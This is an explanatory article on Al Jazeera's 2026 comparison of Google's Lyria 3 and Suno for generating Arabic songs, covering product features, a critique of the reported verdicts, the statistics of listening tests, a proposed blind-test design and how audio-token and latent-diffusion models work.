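# Al Jazeera's 2026 comparison of Lyria 3 and Suno on Arabic songs

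## Lyria 3 and Suno in February 2026

Lyria 3 and Suno are AI systems that make songs. Google DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, makes Lyria 3, which most people use through Gemini, Google's chat assistant. Suno is made by an American start-up of the same name and has been open to the public since 2023. In February 2026, Google opened Lyria 3 to Arabic users for Ramadan, and Al Jazeera Net, the Qatari broadcaster's Arabic news site, compared the two systems on Arabic songs.

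Lyria 3 and Suno are music generators, models that turn a prompt into a finished recording with voice and instruments already mixed. The prompt is text, sometimes with an image, and can include lyrics. It can be as loose as "a sad song about rain", or it can name the genre, tempo, instruments and kind of singer.

A computer stores that recording as a waveform, a long series of air-pressure measurements called samples. The sample rate is the number of samples per second, which is 44,100 (44.1 kHz) for a compact disc. At that rate, a music generator has to turn a few words of text into about 1.3 million samples for a 30-second clip or about 21 million for an eight-minute song, and twice as many for stereo.

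### Lyria 3 in the Gemini app

Google released Lyria 3 on Wednesday 18 February 2026. Bloomberg Law's *Google Gemini, Apple Add Music-Focused Generative AI Features* (2026) covered the release the same day, along with music features from Apple. Two Google product managers, Yawili and Hamed Torres (2026), explained in *A new way to express yourself* that users could describe an idea or upload a photo or video and get a 30-second track within seconds. The track could have vocals or be instrumental, and it came with cover art from Nano Banana, Google's image generator. Lyria 3 also wrote lyrics if the user had none, which Google presented as an advance on earlier Lyria models.

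According to *Gemini's Music Generator*, an article in the AI newsletter The Batch, Lyria 3 accepts only text. When a user uploads a photo or video, Gemini writes a description of it and passes that to Lyria 3. A song made from a photo of a family dinner is therefore based on Gemini's description of the dinner.

Google DeepMind's *How to create effective prompts with Lyria* said that more detailed prompts gave users more control. McHugh-Johnson (2026), in *6 tips for prompting Lyria 3 in the Gemini app*, suggested naming a genre and an era first, then instruments, then the voice, which could be male or female, baritone or soprano, gravelly or breathy, or a whole choir. If the user named no instruments, Lyria picked ones that suited the genre. Users could type their own lyrics after "Lyrics:" and put words for backing singers to echo in parentheses. McHugh-Johnson advised keeping these lyrics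 short because the track lasted only 30 seconds. Users could download the finished track as an MP3 audio file or an MP4 video.

The feature was free to Gemini users aged 18 and over, and paying subscribers got higher limits. Every track carried SynthID, Google's inaudible watermark, so anyone could upload the file to Gemini and ask whether Google's AI had made it. A prompt that named a famous singer produced a track in a similar style or mood, and filters compared the output with existing music. Yawili and Hamed Torres conceded that this approach "might not be foolproof".

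Google also wrote that "the goal of these tracks isn't to create a musical masterpiece", but to give people a fun way to express themselves. Its sample prompts, for a slow jam about a sock looking for its match and a song about a dog called Duncan on a hike, fit that aim. It seems fair to judge Lyria 3 partly by what Google offered. A critic who faults a Gemini track for having no second verse has a point about its usefulness to musicians, but Google had promised only a short personal clip.

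### The Arabic beta

Lyria 3 launched in English, German, Spanish, French, Hindi, Japanese, Korean and Portuguese, but not Arabic. Google said it planned to add more languages. A day later, on 19 February, its Middle East and North Africa team announced Arabic support in *Ramadan greetings, now customized using Lyria 3 & Nano Banana* (2026). The Arabic beta was for users around the world, and was due immediately on the Gemini website and over the following days on mobile. Google had released the whole feature in beta, not only the Arabic version.

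Press reports disagree slightly about this sequence. Arab News' *Google launches AI music model in English, Arabic* (2026), updated on 18 February, listed Arabic but not German among the available languages. Nawar (2026), in *You Can Now Create Arabic Music with Google's Lyria 3*, dated the launch to Thursday 19 February. Google's two posts agree with each other and are better evidence. On the 18th, Arab News was already quoting the Ramadan prompt from the regional announcement, so its reporters had probably seen that material early.

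Lyria 3 reached Arabic speakers as part of a Ramadan promotion. The post suggested the prompt "an upbeat, modern Arabic fusion track for Ramadan" and advertised greeting cards that users could personalize in Arabic or English. The regional team also adapted the sample prompts, changing Duncan the dog to a cat called Katkoot and the mother's home-cooked plantains to rice and beans. The 30-second limit and the sentence about not aiming at a masterpiece were unchanged.

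Google did not say whether "available in Arabic" meant that Gemini accepts music requests in Arabic, that Lyria 3 sings in Arabic, or both. The Batch assumed the original eight languages were those of the lyrics, which is the natural reading for a song generator. The announcement also did not mention dialect, which matters to users in Cairo or Riyadh, where the language of popular songs differs considerably from the Arabic used in the news.

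### Suno's two models

In February 2026, the Suno model an Arabic speaker could use depended on whether they paid. The newest was v5, which Suno's model timeline dates to September 2025 and which remained current until Suno released v5.5 on 26 March 2026 (*Introducing v5.5*, 2026). Only subscribers to the two paid plans, Pro and Premier, could use v5, according to Suno's *Introducing v5*. Everyone else had v4.5-all, a free model that appears between v5 and v5.5 in *What's New*, Suno's running list of releases. Suno's *Spring Sale*, a price list from after the March release, still assigned v4.5-all to the free plan.

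Anyone who tried both products without paying at the time was comparing Google's newest music model with Suno's second best. Suno's advertising described v5 as having "flawless structural coherence" and natural vocals, but included no measurements to support this.

The most obvious difference between the products was track length. Suno's 2023 model could generate up to one minute and 20 seconds. The limit later rose to two minutes, then four, and then eight with v4.5 in May 2025. Suno's *Introducing v4.5* promised that quality would hold for the full eight minutes, and v5 had the same maximum. (Suno's notice of the free v4.5-all gives no length.) Eight minutes is 16 times the 30 seconds Gemini allowed. It leaves room for verses, a repeated chorus and an instrumental passage, while a Lyria 3 track in February 2026 had room for perhaps a verse or a chorus.

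Suno's free plan, called Basic in its *What type of plan do I have?*, came with 50 credits a day, enough for ten songs. Pro came with 2,500 credits a month, for up to 500 songs, and Premier with 10,000, for up to 2,000. Suno's App Store listing priced Pro at $10 a month and Premier at $30, and yearly billing lowered these to $8 and $24 a month. Only paying subscribers could use their songs commercially. According to Suno's *FAQs*, subscribing later did not give users commercial rights to songs they had made on the free plan.

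Suno specialized in music and had a much smaller audience than Gemini. It had more than two million paid subscribers and over $300 million in annual recurring revenue as of February, according to Axios' *Suno launches new AI music models with Warner, BMG* (2026). The Batch compared those two million with Gemini's 750 million users, but Suno's figure includes only paying subscribers, while Gemini is a general assistant and most of its users may never have asked it for a song. The Batch also reported that Suno had stopped generating music from scratch after a settlement with a record company. Suno contradicts this on its own pages, where it tells users to type a description and receive new songs.

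### Writing and extending a song in Suno

In Suno's Simple mode, the user wrote one description of the style and subject, and Suno supplied the lyrics. Custom mode had separate boxes for style, lyrics and title. Suno's *Create Music with Text* explains that each request produced two versions in either mode, and the user kept whichever sounded better. Comparing that version with another product's first result for the same prompt unintentionally gives Suno a small advantage.

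Custom mode was the more useful of the two modes for anyone with their own Arabic words, such as a poem or a verse for a relative's wedding. Suno's *Can I use my own lyrics?* confirmed that users kept the rights to any original lyrics they entered. Users could also mark sections of the song in the lyrics box with tags in square brackets, such as [Verse] or [Chorus]. *Using Metatags*, an early Suno page, likened these tags to stage directions in a screenplay, because they guide the performance but are not sung. Suno's *Create in V4.5* encouraged users of that version to add fuller directions in the same box.

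*Prompting Suno with Song Structure Tags for Better Composition*, an unofficial user guide from How to Prompt Suno, warned that Suno's songs often followed a different pattern from the one set by the structure tags. It called the Intro tag "notoriously unreliable" and recommended asking for a short instrumental intro instead.

A user who wanted more music, or a different ending, turned to Extend. Suno's *How do I make my song longer?* gives the steps:

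1. Find the song in the library and choose Extend from its menu.
2. Write the lyrics for the new part only.
3. Pick the point where the new part should begin, if not at the end, and press Create.
4. Listen to the results and choose Get Whole Song on the favourite, which joins both parts into one track.

According to the older Suno FAQ, free users could also use Extend, and a song could be extended any number of times. If the user left the style box empty, the model tried to match the style of the existing clip. Extend could also shorten a song that ran too long if the user chose an earlier point and entered only "[end]".

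Suno's paying subscribers had more tools. The *V4.5* help pages describe a song editor for reordering and rewriting sections, sliders that made the result more conventional or stranger, and a tool for extracting stems, which are separate tracks for single parts of a recording, such as the voice or the drums. A subscriber could use these tools to fix one bad line and keep the rest. Google's February announcements describe no way to lengthen a Lyria 3 track or redo part of one, so a Gemini user who found a mispronounced word in the middle of a clip would have had to generate it all again.

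Suno said much less about Arabic than Google did. In its announcements of v4.5 and v5, it discussed genres, voices and sound quality but named no languages. Its App Store listing gives ten languages for the app, including Hindi, Indonesian and Russian but not Arabic. That list covers the app's menus and buttons, so it is poor evidence of which languages the model can sing in. The instructions for Custom mode set no limit on the language of the lyrics. An Arabic speaker could therefore paste in Arabic lyrics and generate a song, but could judge Suno's pronunciation only by listening to the result.

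### The two products side by side

| | Lyria 3 in Gemini | Suno |
|---|---|---|
| Newest model in February 2026 | Lyria 3, from 18 February | v5, from September 2025, for subscribers; v4.5-all on the free plan |
| Longest track from one request | 30 seconds | 8 minutes on v5 |
| Own lyrics | Yes, after "Lyrics:" | Yes, in Custom mode |
| Control of sections | Description in the prompt | Description, plus tags in square brackets |
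| Lengthening a song | Not in Google's announcements | Extend, on all plans |
| Price | Free for adults; higher limits for subscribers | Free for 10 songs a day; $10 or $30 a month for more |
| Arabic | Beta from 19 February | Not in the v4.5 or v5 announcements; app menus in ten other languages |

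## What Al Jazeera compared and what it concluded

Al Jazeera Net attributed the differences between Suno's and Lyria 3's Arabic songs to the design of the two systems. It said that Suno predicts audio tokens (codes that each stand for part of a short slice of sound) much as a language model predicts words, while Lyria models the sound wave. Alanbatnews' *Suno AI vs. Lyria 3*, an English article on the website of the Jordanian newspaper Al Anbat, gives the same explanation for the two products' Arabic songs. The article does not mention Al Jazeera, but the content matches so closely that it is probably a summary of the Al Jazeera piece. If it is not, its verdicts cannot be attributed to Al Jazeera.

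The article has no date or named author, but it was probably written between 18 February 2026, when Google released Lyria 3, and late March. The writer knew of Lyria 3 but still looked forward to a time when "Lyria will offer APIs to generate complete songs". (An API lets developers use a model from inside their own software.) Android Authority's *Gemini can now turn your musical ideas into 3-minute songs*, from 26 March, lists the Gemini API among the places where Lyria 3 became available that week. This timing fits a February original. The page also has an unfilled placeholder where a headline should be, a sign that software assembled the page and perhaps condensed or translated the text.

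The article describes no test procedure. It includes no song titles, lyrics or scores, and no information about the Suno version, the number of tracks or the listeners. Its only prompt is an example for readers to copy. Al Jazeera's journalists may have listened to dozens of songs, and a summary could easily omit those details. But a writer could also have produced every sentence of the Jordanian text from product descriptions. Some of it almost certainly came from them, since nobody can determine a file's sample rate or detect an inaudible watermark by listening.

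### Expressive singing from Suno, clean instruments from Lyria

According to Alanbatnews, Suno's main strength is song structure. It distinguishes verses, choruses and bridges (contrasting passages, usually late in a song), so it can produce long, coherent pieces. This is plausible, but Suno won on this point by default, because Gemini's clips were too short in February 2026 to test Lyria 3 in the same way.

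Alanbatnews also credits Suno with capturing the spirit and vocal expression of Arabic songs, especially in popular genres, and attributes this to a large database of contemporary Arabic songs. Arabic speakers can judge the singing by listening, but they can't tell from it what Suno was trained on. A model trained on few Arabic songs might still produce expressive Arabic vocals based on pop in other languages.

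Suno's weakness is "digital noise". Alanbatnews reports that the frequencies of the instruments sometimes blend with those of the voice, which makes the parts harder to separate later. Instruments and voices share frequencies in every recording, so overlap alone cannot be the fault. The useful part of the complaint is that the parts are harder to separate, which anyone can check by extracting the voice as a stem and listening for traces of the oud. "Sometimes" does not indicate how many songs have this problem.

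Alanbatnews praises Lyria for its sound, describing the audio as crystal clear and comparable to a studio recording, with a sample rate of "44.1 kHz or higher". Google's Arabic developer guide, *إنشاء الموسيقى باستخدام Lyria 3.5* ("Generating music with Lyria 3.5"), lists 44.1 kHz stereo for both Lyria 3 Clip, the 30-second model, and the later Lyria 3.5. That supports the figure but not "or higher". A high sample rate allows fine detail but doesn't guarantee good sound, since a noisy recording can also be saved at 44.1 kHz.

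The article also counts the SynthID watermark as an advantage, on the grounds that it protects rights and so makes Lyria safer for professionals. This seems to confuse identifying a track's origin with protecting the rights to it. According to Google's *Build with Lyria 3, our newest music generation model*, the watermark shows that Google's AI made a track, even after someone has modified the audio. That helps a radio station find out where a track came from, but it does little for a composer in a dispute over who owns the melody.

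Alanbatnews says Lyria accounts for the "physics of the instrument". According to the article, Lyria accurately simulates the resonance of the strings in pieces for the oud, a short-necked lute, or the qanun, a plucked zither. The article therefore recommends it for instrumental pieces and soundtracks. It doesn't provide a recording of a real oud or an oud piece generated by Suno for comparison.

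That last omission recurs throughout the article. Alanbatnews praises Suno's singing without assessing Lyria's, and praises Lyria's oud without assessing Suno's. A reader who wants an oud solo therefore can't tell whether Lyria's is better. The article comes close to comparing the two on the same quality only when it discusses clarity.

According to Alanbatnews, both systems produce coherent melodies and imitate Eastern scales but fall short in improvisation, because they work from statistical patterns and miss its essence. The article also mentions difficulties with complex rhythms and with quarter tones, which are intervals half the size of the smallest step on a piano. The judgement on improvisation may well be right, but the reason is weak, because Suno's expressive singing, which the article admires, also comes from statistical patterns. A solo that wandered without developing its opening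 phrase would be better grounds for criticism, though a 30-second clip gives even a human player little time to develop anything.

The article concludes that the two tools serve different markets, with Suno for "outreach and emotion" and Lyria for "professionalism and sonic creativity". The description of Lyria seems inconsistent with what was available in February, when Gemini offered short personal clips and Suno's subscribers already had a song editor. Someone making a soundtrack might prefer Lyria's sound but still find Suno the more professional tool.

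ProducerAI, a platform for making and refining songs, was a better candidate for professional work. It joined Google Labs on 24 February and used a preview version of Lyria 3. Roman (2026), in *ProducerAI*, wrote that its makers built it with and for artists, from beginners to the Grammy-winning rapper Lecrae. Alanbatnews does not say which Lyria product its verdict is about.

### The prompting advice and the "Add Section" function

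For Suno, Alanbatnews recommends Custom mode, with tags in square brackets to mark the intro, verses, chorus, bridge and outro. It advises users to describe the style in detail, such as "acoustic Arabic pop, oud, emotional, slow rhythm, female vocals, high quality". It also advises them to describe the texture of the voice as rough, soft, ethereal or powerful instead of naming famous artists. For a voice like that of the Egyptian singer Umm Kulthum, a user would ask for a powerful, low female voice.

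Most of this agrees with Suno's own guidance. Suno's *Lyrics improvements on Web* (July 2026) still told users to label the sections of a song. But the article's list of tags begins with the intro tag, which the unofficial guide from How to Prompt Suno had singled out as unreliable.

If a song starts well but ends too soon, Alanbatnews suggests using Extend and then merging the parts into one file, which matches Suno's instructions. Another option is to add a section in Suno's song editor, as Suno's *How to Use* explains. The user clicks a plus sign between two sections, sets the number of beats, writes the new lyrics and presses Create Section. Suno then offers two versions to preview, and the user accepts one or tries again.

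The advice for Lyria is harder to follow. Alanbatnews tells users to begin with a 30-second introduction of taqasim, the improvised instrumental solos of Arabic music, then use an "Add Section" feature to bring in the lyrics gradually. In February, a 30-second introduction would have taken up a Gemini user's whole track. Google's help page *Generate music with Gemini Apps*, which dates from after longer tracks became available, explains how to create, download and share a song, but not how to add a section to one.

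Longer tracks did not clearly solve the problem for Arabic speakers either. Google's March announcement, *Create longer musical tracks in Gemini app with Lyria 3 Pro* (2026), listed eight supported languages, which did not include Arabic.

Other Google products came closer to the description:

- The Music AI Sandbox, a set of experimental tools for musicians, had an Extend feature for taking an existing piece in new directions, which Google DeepMind (2025) described almost a year before the comparison.
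- Google AI Studio, a website for developers, has a Composer mode in which the user builds a Lyria 3 song section by section and sets the timing and intensity of each part. Google released it together with the API, so it came too late for a writer who still expected the API.
- Google Flow Music later offered "Selective Section Painting" with Lyria 3.5. According to The Decoder's *Google's Lyria 3.5 music model now lets users edit individual track sections*, users could change part of a track or grow a short melody into a full song.

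Google's published descriptions of these don't mention an "Add Section" button, but Udio, a rival music generator, has one. Udio's *Extend your song* shows a menu with "Add Intro", "Add Section" and "Add Outro", and allows up to ten sections in total. Udio's general guide lists the same three choices. The rest of the advice also fits Udio, because its early versions made segments of about 33 seconds that users then extended. Former DeepMind employees founded Udio, which might have made a mix-up easier.

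Someone most likely attributed Udio's function to Lyria. The writer may instead have meant ProducerAI, which was available in late February, ran on Lyria 3 and made whole songs, but Roman's announcement includes no such function. Either way, anyone following the advice in Gemini would have been stuck at the second step. This makes it less likely that the writer had tried the whole procedure there, and is a reason to be careful with the verdicts given without evidence.

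### How much a handful of songs can show

If Al Jazeera did run a typical journalistic listening test, with a few prompts, one track from each system and a reporter's opinion, how much could it have shown?

Small tests can produce lopsided scores by chance. If the two systems are equally good, each pair of songs is a coin toss, and five pairs can turn out in 32 equally likely ways. Suno wins exactly four pairs in five of those ways and all five in one, so it has a 6 in 32 chance, or about 19%, of winning at least four. Lyria has the same chance. A journalist who treats four or more wins by either system as a clear victory therefore has a 37.5% chance of reporting one when the systems are equally good. One system or the other would win all five pairs one time in 16.

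The same 80% score is much stronger evidence in a larger test. With 50 pairs, a given system would win at least 40 by luck only about once in 80,000 tests.

This arithmetic is valid only if the pairs are independent. Ten colleagues who hear the same five pairs do not give 50 independent results. If Lyria garbles the first line of one song, all ten will mark it down, so one chance error is counted ten times.

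Choosing among takes creates a bias that testing more songs will not remove. Suppose the tester keeps the better of Suno's two versions and compares it with a single Lyria track. If the systems are equally good, each of the three tracks is equally likely to be the best, so Suno wins two times in three. Over five independent pairs, Suno wins at least four about 46% of the time, compared with 19% if it also had only one version. The song editor adds to this bias because the user can choose again for every new section.

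The effect of length is harder to predict. A full song can impress listeners with a returning chorus, but it also has more lines to mispronounce and more time to become dull. Cutting the Suno song to 30 seconds helps only if the cut is fair. The first 30 seconds may be mostly introduction, while choosing the best 30 seconds favors Suno, because Lyria's clip wasn't selected from a longer song. Comparing the passages in which both systems sing the same lines avoids both problems.

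Prompts are a bigger worry because Alanbatnews recommends different ones for the two systems. Its Suno example specifies emotion and a female singer, while its advice for Lyria is to request sonic texture and an instrumental opening. A tester who followed both would probably find Suno emotional and Lyria good at instruments, which is very nearly the article's conclusion. Some of that difference would come from the prompts.

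Listeners' existing beliefs can also affect their judgment. Someone who has just read that Lyria models the waveform with "professional-grade quality" is likely to listen for clarity and forgive a stiff vocal, while someone who thinks of Suno as the song specialist may do the reverse. This can happen even when listeners are honest, and it is hard to correct for afterwards, so the remedy is to hide the models' names from them.

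### A blind test for Arabic songs

In a blind listening test, listeners do not know which system made which clip. For Lyria 3 and Suno, a fair version might run as follows:

1. Commission about 100 short lyrics from several writers, divided among Egyptian, Gulf and Levantine dialects and formal Arabic. New lyrics matter, because either model may have heard a famous song in training.
2. Write one prompt for each lyric before generating anything, and give both systems the same prompt and the same Arabic spelling, including any marks for short vowels.
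3. Record the date, the plan and the exact model, since Suno's free and paid users had different ones.
4. Accept the first Lyria track, and toss a coin to choose between Suno's two versions. Keep the bad ones.
5. Cut both tracks to the same sung lines, match their loudness and file format, and remove the titles and cover art. Loudness needs particular care, because listeners tend to prefer the louder of two similar clips.
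6. Play the pairs in random order to native speakers of the dialect in question.

Listeners should answer separate questions about the voice, the words, the music and the sound. A single overall preference would hide the trade-off that Al Jazeera's comparison was supposedly about, in which one system sings better and the other sounds cleaner. The simplest way to check the words is to have listeners write down what they hear before they see the lyrics. A few pairs should be the same clip twice. Listeners who report a strong preference between identical clips are guessing or trying to please the tester, so their other answers should count for less.

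The claims about instruments need a separate test, with oud and qanun players judging music without lyrics. Both systems would get the same requests, and the testers would include real recordings without telling the players. If the players could not tell the real oud from Lyria's, that would support the claim about Lyria's "physics of the instrument". If they rated Suno's oud as highly as Lyria's, the results would undermine the article's division of labour between the two systems.

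The test needs 100 lyrics because moderate differences are hard to detect with fewer. Each lyric counts as one win for whichever system most listeners preferred. If one system is truly good enough to win 65% of the time, a test with 100 lyrics has a little over an 80% chance of giving it at least 61 wins. If the systems were equally good, one or the other would win that many by luck only about 3.5% of the time. With 50 lyrics, the chance of an equally convincing result drops to about one half. The songs would be cheap, since the 200 tracks needed from Suno fit well within one month of the Pro plan. Most of the expense would be the writers' and listeners' time.

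A test with equal prompts also has a drawback, because skilled users adapt their prompts to the system. A second round could allow for this by giving an experienced user of each system the same lyrics, one hour of work and the same number of attempts. The first round would be more useful to casual users, and the second to musicians.

An informal test can show that a fault exists, because one clip in which Lyria turns a common Arabic word into nonsense is enough to prove it. It can also reveal a large difference between systems, such as one failing to sing in Arabic at all. It is much worse at showing that a fault is rare. A system that makes errors in 45% of its songs will still produce five in a row without errors about one time in twenty.

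Someone choosing between the products may also find an afternoon of testing with their own lyrics more useful than any published average. A person who wants one song for a cousin's wedding can try both products and keep the best take. That selection would ruin a comparison, but it is sensible here because the guests will hear only the chosen song.

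## Audio tokens, waveforms and latent diffusion

Alanbatnews' technical contrast between Suno and Lyria is only partly correct. Alanbatnews says Suno predicts audio tokens, which is probably right for the main part of the system, although Suno has not published the design of v5 or any later model. It also says Lyria 3 models the sound wave, which is wrong if taken literally. Lyria 3 generates a compressed representation of the sound, and a decoder turns it into a waveform.

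Both systems therefore seem to compress sound before they generate it. Suno compresses it into a sequence of codes from a fixed list, while Lyria 3 uses a sequence of continuous numbers.

### Generating sound sample by sample

A 30-second stereo clip at 44.1 kHz consists of 2,646,000 numbers, called samples. The most direct way to generate it is to predict the first sample, then the second from the first, and so on to the end. DeepMind's WaveNet worked this way in 2016, making one prediction per sample. Modrzejewski, Kurkowska and Herremans (2026), in *A Tutorial on Generative Models for Music Audio*, count it among the models that proved a neural network could produce audio sample by sample.

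Music generators rarely work this way, mainly because it takes so much computation. At one millisecond per prediction, the 30-second clip would take 44 minutes. The model would also have trouble keeping time, because a drum beat from two seconds earlier lies 88,200 samples back in each channel, and a single sample contains almost no information about the music. *Neural audio codecs*, an explainer from the French AI laboratory Kyutai, includes a recording generated by a language model trained naively on raw audio, with a warning about the noise.

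Diffusion, which starts from noise and removes it in steps, can also work directly on the waveform. Google's Noise2Music (2023) did this with a cascade of models and produced 30-second clips at 24 kHz. Alanbatnews's account of Lyria would fairly describe WaveNet or Noise2Music.

### Predicting audio tokens

A neural audio codec shortens the sequence. Its encoder turns sound into codes, and its decoder turns them back into sound. Developers train the two together on real recordings so that the decoded sound is as close as possible to the original.

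Meta's MusicGen (2023) is old, but its developers documented it unusually well. As Modrzejewski and colleagues explain, its codec, EnCodec, splits 32 kHz mono sound into 50 frames a second and represents each frame with four tokens. Each token identifies one of 2,048 entries in a table called a codebook. At 200 tokens a second, a 30-second clip becomes 6,000 tokens instead of 960,000 samples.

The first of the four tokens describes the frame roughly, and each later token corrects some of the remaining error. Suppose a frame were the single number 7.3. If the first codebook contained 0, 5 and 10, the codec would choose 5, leaving an error of 2.3. If the second contained −2, 0 and 2, the codec would choose 2, reducing the error to 0.3. A real frame is a list of numbers, but the procedure is the same.

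MusicGen's tokens compress audio by a factor of about 230. Each token is a choice among 2,048 entries, which takes 11 bits, so 200 tokens a second use 2,200 bits. Ordinary 16-bit audio at 32 kHz uses 512,000 bits a second.

A transformer, the type of neural network behind most language models, then learns to predict the tokens. If x₁, x₂ and so on are the tokens and c is the prompt, the probability of a whole clip is a product:

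p(x) = p(x₁ | c) × p(x₂ | x₁, c) × … × p(xₙ | x₁, …, xₙ₋₁, c)

Each factor is the probability of one token given the prompt and all the tokens before it. Training adjusts the network to give high probability to the token that came next in real music. To make a new clip, the program draws a token from the predicted probabilities, adds it to the sequence and predicts again. Researchers call this autoregression, and language models generate text the same way. The codec's decoder then turns the tokens into a waveform.

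Predicting 6,000 tokens one at a time is still slow, so MusicGen predicts the four streams together. It delays the second stream by one step, the third by two and the fourth by three, so that a correction can still depend on the sketch it corrects. With the delay, a 30-second clip takes 1,503 steps.

"Token" can also mean two different things. Acoustic tokens, such as EnCodec's, contain enough detail for a decoder to rebuild the sound. Semantic tokens keep mainly the words, pitch and timing, and leave out much of the timbre (the quality that distinguishes an oud from a piano on the same note). Another model has to turn them into audio. So a company that says its system predicts tokens may not have explained how the system makes its final sound.

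### Latent diffusion

Latent diffusion also begins with an encoder and a decoder, but its encoder produces lists of continuous numbers, called audio latents, instead of rounding its output to entries in a table. Each latent describes a slice of sound, and the sequence can be very short. The song generator described in the paper *DiffRhythm 2* (2025) uses five latents a second, or 150 for a 30-second clip.

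The method has five steps:

1. Train the encoder and decoder on real recordings, so that the decoder can rebuild the sound from the latents.
2. Take the latents of a real recording, z₀, and mix them with random noise, e. The mixture is zₜ = aₜz₀ + sₜe, where aₜ and sₜ set the proportions. As t grows, aₜ shrinks and sₜ grows until almost nothing but noise remains.
3. Train a network to work out which noise went into the mixture, given zₜ, t and the prompt c. The training loss is the average of ‖e − ê(zₜ, t, c)‖², the squared difference between the real noise e and the network's estimate ê.
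4. To make new music, start from pure noise and use the network's estimates to remove it over many steps.
5. Pass the clean latents through the decoder, which produces the waveform.

An estimate of the noise is enough to recover the original value from the mixture. Suppose the original value z₀ is 2, the noise is −1, and the proportions are 0.6 and 0.8. The mixture is then 0.6 × 2 + 0.8 × (−1) = 0.4. If a network receives 0.4 and correctly estimates the noise as −1, the original is (0.4 + 0.8) / 0.6 = 2. In practice the estimate is poor when the mixture is mostly noise, so generation takes many small steps.

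The t in these formulas tracks progress through the diffusion process, not time in the song. Each step revises the whole clip at once, so the end can influence the beginning, whereas a token model generates the clip in order from start to finish. A longer clip does not necessarily need more steps, although each step takes more computation.

### What Google has disclosed about Lyria 3

Google DeepMind's *Lyria 3* (2026), the system's model card, describes the architecture in one sentence: Lyria 3 "utilizes latent diffusion, applied to temporal audio latents". "Temporal" presumably means the latents follow one another in time. The Batch also understood it this way and described Lyria 3 as removing noise from representations of slices of audio.

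The diffusion network works only on latents, and the decoder turns these into individual audio samples, so the network doesn't model the waveform directly. The clear sound that Alanbatnews praised in Lyria therefore also depends on the decoder, which can produce poor audio from good latents. Modrzejewski and colleagues report that decoders working from highly compressed latents tend to lose high frequencies and parts of the stereo image.

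Alanbatnews may still have been trying to say something true. Lyria 3's latents are continuous, like a sound wave, and the system does not have to round them to the nearest codebook entry. *SongBloom* (2025), a paper on another song generator, suggests that discrete tokens may be "suboptimal for inherently continuous audio signals". A writer who had read that Lyria uses a continuous representation of sound could easily have shortened this to "the sound wave". But Suno also outputs a waveform, so having a waveform as output does not distinguish Lyria from it.

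Google DeepMind trained Lyria 3 on audio with text captions at several levels of detail, after removing duplicates and filtering for safety and quality. The model card also mentions three stages of training:

- **Conditional pre-training.** This probably means the main run, in which the network learns to remove noise from many recordings with their captions as prompts.
- **Supervised fine-tuning.** Developers normally use this stage to continue training on a smaller, carefully chosen set of examples.
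- **Reinforcement learning from human and critic feedback.** People, and probably an automatic judge, score the model's output, and training makes high-scoring output more likely. Developers usually add a penalty for moving too far from the earlier model, so that it does not learn to please the judge with strange sounds.

The card lists these stages among its safety measures, so it is unclear how much of the feedback concerned singing or sound quality rather than unacceptable content. Google has not published the model's size, the number of latents per second, the number of diffusion steps or the design of the decoder. It reports that Lyria 3 "improved significantly" on Lyria 2 in audio fidelity, but gives no figures.

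Lyria 3 may also include a language model. The card lists lyrics as text among its outputs, and a diffusion model for audio latents does not write text. According to Google's developer guide, every response from Lyria 3 Clip contains the song's lyrics and structure along with the audio. If another component writes that structure first and the diffusion model follows it, Lyria 3 combines the two approaches that Alanbatnews treated as opposites. The structure could equally be a description written afterwards, and Google has not said which.

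Google has also built token models. Its MusicLM (2023) predicted semantic tokens, then coarse acoustic tokens, then fine ones. Magenta RealTime, an open model Google released in 2025 for live performance, also predicts audio tokens. Google evidently chose diffusion for Lyria 3 rather than using it for all its music models.

### What Suno has disclosed

The best-documented Suno model is Bark, which the company released with its code in 2023. Bark is mainly a text-to-speech model, though it can also produce music and sound effects. Hugging Face, a website that hosts AI models, describes it as a series of three transformers:

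1. The first turns text into semantic tokens.
2. The second turns the semantic tokens into coarse acoustic tokens, using the first two of EnCodec's codebooks.
3. The third fills in the finer codebooks, for a total of eight.

According to *Bark*, Hugging Face's guide for programmers, only the model's first two transformers predict each token from earlier ones. The third works through the codebooks in turn and can use tokens on both sides of the one it is predicting. So even in Bark, the comparison with a language model applies to the content and the rough sound but not the fine detail.

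Bark is not the model behind Suno's songs, and the main evidence about how those songs are generated comes from interviews with Mikey Shulman, Suno's co-founder and chief executive. In 2024 he told the AI podcast Latent Space that Suno's system is "a language model" that predicts "the next tiny little bit of audio". He said that Suno turned audio into discrete codes in a way at least similar to open-source systems, and that much of the company's "secret sauce" lay in how it did so. He also expected Suno's models to stay fairly small, because they had to generate tokens as fast as the user could listen.

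Sequoia Capital's *Suno's Mikey Shulman*, an interview recorded after the release of v5.5, is the most recent statement on the subject. Shulman said Suno chose autoregression over diffusion because it wanted full songs more than crisp audio. He was describing an early decision, so this does not prove that v5 worked the same way. But he defended the choice and mentioned no change, which makes a complete switch to diffusion unlikely.

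In the same interview, Shulman described Suno's approach almost exactly as Alanbatnews described Lyria's, which complicates the contrast Alanbatnews drew. He said that music is "just a sound wave", a continuous number sampled 48,000 times a second, and that Suno had set out to model that. He was explaining why Suno did not build in musical rules, such as the 12 notes of Western music. Earlier, he had credited the company's first breakthroughs to compressing audio very efficiently. Modelling the sound wave is evidently compatible with predicting tokens, and people in the industry use the phrase loosely.

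Suno's announcements of its newer models do not explain how the models generate sound. *Introducing v6* (Shulman, 2026), for example, describes three new models and several editing features. Modrzejewski and colleagues list the architecture of every Suno model from v3 to v6 as undisclosed. This is reasonable even after Shulman's interviews, because his podcast remark does not specify the codec, the order of the stages or the model version.

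Some outside observers suspect that Suno also uses diffusion. Stewart (2026), in *How AI Music Works*, wrote that Suno "appears to" combine autoregression with a diffusion stage that improves audio fidelity, but noted that the details are proprietary. This is plausible, since several published song generators work that way, and it would fit Shulman's statements if the token model composes the song and the diffusion model only refines the sound. It remains an inference, but if it is right, the contrast in Alanbatnews is even weaker, because both companies would use diffusion to produce the final sound.

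### Whether the design explains the songs

It is reasonable to expect the design to matter. A token model works by autoregression, generating each bit of music based on everything it has already produced, which resembles the way a melody develops. In Amplify Partners' *How to Build AI That Creates Music, with Suno CEO, Mikey Shulman* (2025), Shulman said this "tends to make for more interesting music", though he admitted that the theory was not well developed. He said, in what he called a cartoon version, that autoregression makes beautiful music that sounds badly recorded, while diffusion makes "great sounding elevator music".

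Alanbatnews reached nearly the same verdict on Suno and Lyria. However, Shulman has an obvious interest in the matter, and his comments date from January 2025, before v5 or Lyria 3 existed. The argument about structure can also favor diffusion, because a diffusion model can adjust a song's opening to fit its ending and a token model cannot.

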